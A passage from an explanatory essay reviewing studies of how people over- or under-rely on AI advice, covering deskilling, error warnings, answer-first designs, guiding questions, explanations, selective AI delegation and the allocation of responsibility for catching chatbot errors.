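MIT News also reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. This figure is based on written answers, in which 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them something. The measured decline is an average across all participants, so it doesn't establish that these 18 got worse. The grouping is also rough, since Rani and colleagues use the same quotation from one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

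A 2025 study of colonoscopy raised a similar concern about doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The rate at which 19 experienced doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

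The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had AI, they decided at random which procedures would use it, so doctors couldn't save the easier patients for one method. But the periods before and after AI was introduced may have differed in other ways, such as the mix of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. Chance could explain part of that pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months tends to drop back afterwards.

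Both studies measured unaided performance in people who were still using AI regularly, and neither shows whether those people had lost skill or had got used to looking less carefully. Either would matter for chatbot users, because people who get worse at a task have less knowledge of their own to check an answer against. Practice alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, so researchers have tried changing what people see or do when they get an answer.

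### Warnings and stated error rates

A warning that an answer may be wrong gives users a reason to check it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants judged whether each tissue sample contained more dark or light cells, which determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples "positive" or "negative" and mislabelled ten, all of them the same kind of sample.

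| Experiment | What participants were told about the AI | Errors on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | About 30% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
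| 3 | Warning, but no AI help | 4% |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third, which used the same warning and task. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it with a warning made errors on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for those who had used it without one, but that difference could be due to chance.

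In the one experiment that tested stating the error rate, people who were told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who were told nothing. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors over accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

The warnings did not make people noticeably more likely to reject the AI's correct labels. This is the ideal outcome, but it was unusually easy to achieve here because participants could check every label by looking at the sample. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact can't check the answer that way. A warning might lead her to check a reliable source, or it might just make her doubt every answer.

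People can also know that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to catch them. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, when the true rate was 17%. But they still followed about a third of its wrong labels. Across all 60 samples, people made about four errors each with the AI, whether or not they had read the warning, and about two without the AI.

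Telling people how accurate an AI is can also correct expectations that are too high. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 Americans read transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and the researchers told half of the participants how accurate it was.

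| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | No change |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The two-point changes could be due to chance. Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Telling people the AI's accuracy therefore made them more cautious about the two worse versions and changed little for the one that was about as accurate as they expected.

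An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which guesses are wrong, so it can only make people more or less cautious about all of them. That helped with the least accurate AI because most of its guesses were false. Even then, people didn't fully use the information. If the AI's choice has a 20% chance of being right, the other two contestants share the remaining 80%, so each is on average twice as likely to be the real one. Participants who knew this AI's accuracy still switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts.

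Few users would object to reading an error rate, but it is hard to find one that applies to their question because rates vary so much by subject. A company's overall figure could reassure people about the questions its chatbot handles worst, so separate figures for law, health and other fields would be more useful. General disclaimers are easier to provide, and many chatbots already display one. But even the successful experiment, by Vicente and Matute, is weak evidence for permanent disclaimers. Its participants read the warning once, on a separate screen just before the task, whereas people who see the same line under every reply may soon stop noticing it.

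### Making people answer first or pause

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. A program might ask for the user's own answer first, or delay showing the AI's. If a user has written down 8 kilograms and the chatbot answers 10, the disagreement gives her a reason to check.

However, answering first doesn't reliably protect people. Everyone in the game-show experiment guessed before seeing the AI's choice, but those who didn't know that their AI adviser was right only 20% of the time still lost five points by switching. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and the AI persuaded many of them to abandon correct answers. These experiments can't show how much worse people would have done without answering first, because everyone did so. A direct test would randomly assign some people to answer first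 and others to see the AI's answer immediately.

Extra time also does not seem to be enough. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people with unlimited time accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with 30 seconds. A compulsory pause could have a different effect, but it would still depend on people using the time to think.

Making people commit to an answer could also lead them to reject correct advice if they become attached to what they wrote. In everyday use, it would be irritating. Someone who has to guess the weight limit before seeing it may type any number to get past the screen. The method suits work in which people already make an independent judgement. For example, a doctor can record her reading of a scan before seeing the AI's, which adds little work and leaves a record of any disagreement.

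### Assistants that ask questions

A chatbot can also ask questions that lead the user towards an answer. If a user wants to know whether a photograph is genuine, the chatbot might ask where the picture first appeared and whether the shadows match. The user then does more of the reasoning and may remember the method next time.

The evidence from the four-week study is suggestive but weak. Rani and colleagues had a language model classify the chatbot's tactics and compared them with participants' accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with lower accuracy during the chat (−0.18, which could be due to chance) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* likewise reports that people tended to do worse on their own after a chatbot immediately gave them the answer.

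But the researchers didn't choose at random who would get questions, and the chatbot adapted to what each person wrote. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy *before* the chat (0.46). Those participants might have learned something in earlier sessions, but it is at least as likely that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. The researchers also examined many tactics at several stages, so a few correlations would look significant by chance. The correlation of 0.29 was barely significant (p = 0.047).

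Some kinds of questioning may do harm. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse on new items (−0.42), and when it played devil's advocate, they did worse during the chat (−0.56). These results have the same weaknesses, but they give reason to doubt that every challenge to the user will help.

Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT News that asking instead of telling is "very much a trade-off between speed and effort". A student who wants to learn might accept the extra effort, but a traveller packing for a flight just wants to know the weight limit. Users do like some questions, such as requests for more detail about their symptoms, but those help the chatbot to answer, whereas guiding questions make users work out the answer themselves. The study also does not establish whether guiding questions help people catch a chatbot's own errors. If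 a chatbot is mistaken about a photograph, its questions may lead the user to the same mistake.

### Evidence and explanations

An explanation lets the user inspect the reasons for an answer as well as its wording. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several forms of explanation, including highlighting the words that influenced the model most, giving reasons in ordinary prose, and setting out the reasoning step by step. The thesis distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which make sense to people, from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can give users unjustified confidence.

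This distinction partly accounts for the result of the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. A model can write plausible reasons for a false claim. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An explanation of why the model is unsure may be more useful, because the reader can then see what to check. Sun's thesis includes a method for producing such explanations in fact-checking.

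Evidence from outside the chatbot is more promising, since relevant links helped people judge both right and wrong answers from Theta, but it is hard to get people to look at it. In a large fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, put a Google search link beside every statement. People clicked it for about 42% of statements without an AI assessment and 37% with one. When the assessment rated a statement as true with high confidence, it reduced clicks by eight percentage points. Showing the evidence before the verdict might reduce this effect, though users in a hurry would probably dislike the delay.

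### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal and colleagues mainly wanted to find out in which cases people should get AI advice. Advice might sometimes do more harm than good if people stop thinking once they see it. The researchers took true and false statements based on Wikipedia and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each was true. They adjusted these estimates using the known answers, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

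In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on screen. The researchers used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, which they tested on another 2,000 people. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer, could search the web, and saw the correct answer after each statement.

| Who decided | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
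| People who always saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI counted as "confident" if it put the probability that a statement was true below roughly a third or above roughly two-thirds. When people had to make every decision, they did better with the AI's advice than without it. Hiding the advice in uncertain cases made no real difference, although Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one of radiologists, in which withholding or blurring some advice did help. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%, but this seems to have harmed their judgement only modestly.

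The larger problem was that people overrode the AI when it was right. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer. According to the researchers' statistical model, participants overrode it mainly because they trusted their own findings too much, and only in small part because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

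People in the puzzle experiments followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, whereas those in the fact-checking experiment trusted the AI too little. The fact-checking participants knew how confident the AI was, could look things up, and had money and feedback to keep them careful. In those conditions, making people more doubtful would probably have lowered their accuracy. Designers therefore need to know which mistake their users are making before they choose a remedy.

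Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about also saves time. The average time people spent per statement fell from about 45 seconds to 20, because they never saw many of the statements. Users would probably welcome that, but no one has a chance to reject the AI's confident errors. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on how accurate the AI's confidence is. The researchers could adjust that confidence because they had a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers, but a chatbot company doesn't have known answers for most of the questions that users ask.

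Human judgement also seems to be becoming less valuable in this task. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, with web search. The model alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. Giving people the uncertain cases would raise that to only 86.7%, while letting people make every decision with the model's advice would lower it to 83.0%. Both predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If the predictions are right, asking ordinary people to review every answer from a strong model could introduce more errors than it removes, at least for neutral facts that anyone can look up.

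### Who should carry the burden

The law already gives users and other human overseers much of the responsibility for catching errors. Vicente and Matute note that the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas such as health care, but that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. Their results are concerning because people supervising a simulated AI repeated about a third of its errors in a task they could do almost perfectly without it.

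The best argument for training users is that only they know enough about their own case to notice when an answer doesn't fit it. A traveller knows which ticket she bought, and a patient knows when the pain started. Training would also still help when they switched to another chatbot. Danry calls for "a new kind of AI literacy", and his colleague Pattie Maes wants schools to teach that people who delegate their thinking don't get better at it. There is some evidence that training works, since it reduced one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's flight simulator. But a short course can't teach users medicine or tax law, and it would have to reach more than a billion people.

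Developers can reduce errors for all their users without anyone changing their habits. They can also measure a model's internal confidence, which in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues was a better guide to its errors than users' own judgement. MIT Media Lab's account of the four-week study also emphasises design, because the same technology can give someone an answer or help them reason towards it. Competition is an obstacle because honest expressions of uncertainty can put users off, as first-person hedges did. Bhattacharya and colleagues favour policies that promote transparency about how well an AI performs, which could make it harder for a company to profit from hiding the AI's weaknesses. Even an honest and accurate chatbot can give bad advice if the user leaves out an important fact.

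Supporters of independent checks can point out that neither users nor companies suffer all the harm from an error, and that courts catch invented citations because someone other than the author looks for them. Institutions can also audit chatbots before relying on them, as broadcasters have done with news answers. But a second person may not be an independent check. Adding another crew member made no difference in Skitka's simulator, where both people saw the same aid. A hospital that asks two doctors to review the same AI recommendation could have this problem too, unless one of them reads the scan before seeing the recommendation. Institutions also can't check the private conversations that make up most chatbot use.

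These arguments conflict less if the responsibility for each kind of error goes to whoever can catch it most easily. A court's filing system could look up every citation automatically, which would be more dependable than reminding thousands of lawyers to do it. If a chatbot invents a date when its internal confidence is low, the responsibility would fall to its developer, because the user can't see that confidence. But if a traveller asks about her cabin bag without mentioning that she bought the cheapest ticket, and the chatbot doesn't ask which ticket she has, only she can catch the mistake before she gets to the gate.
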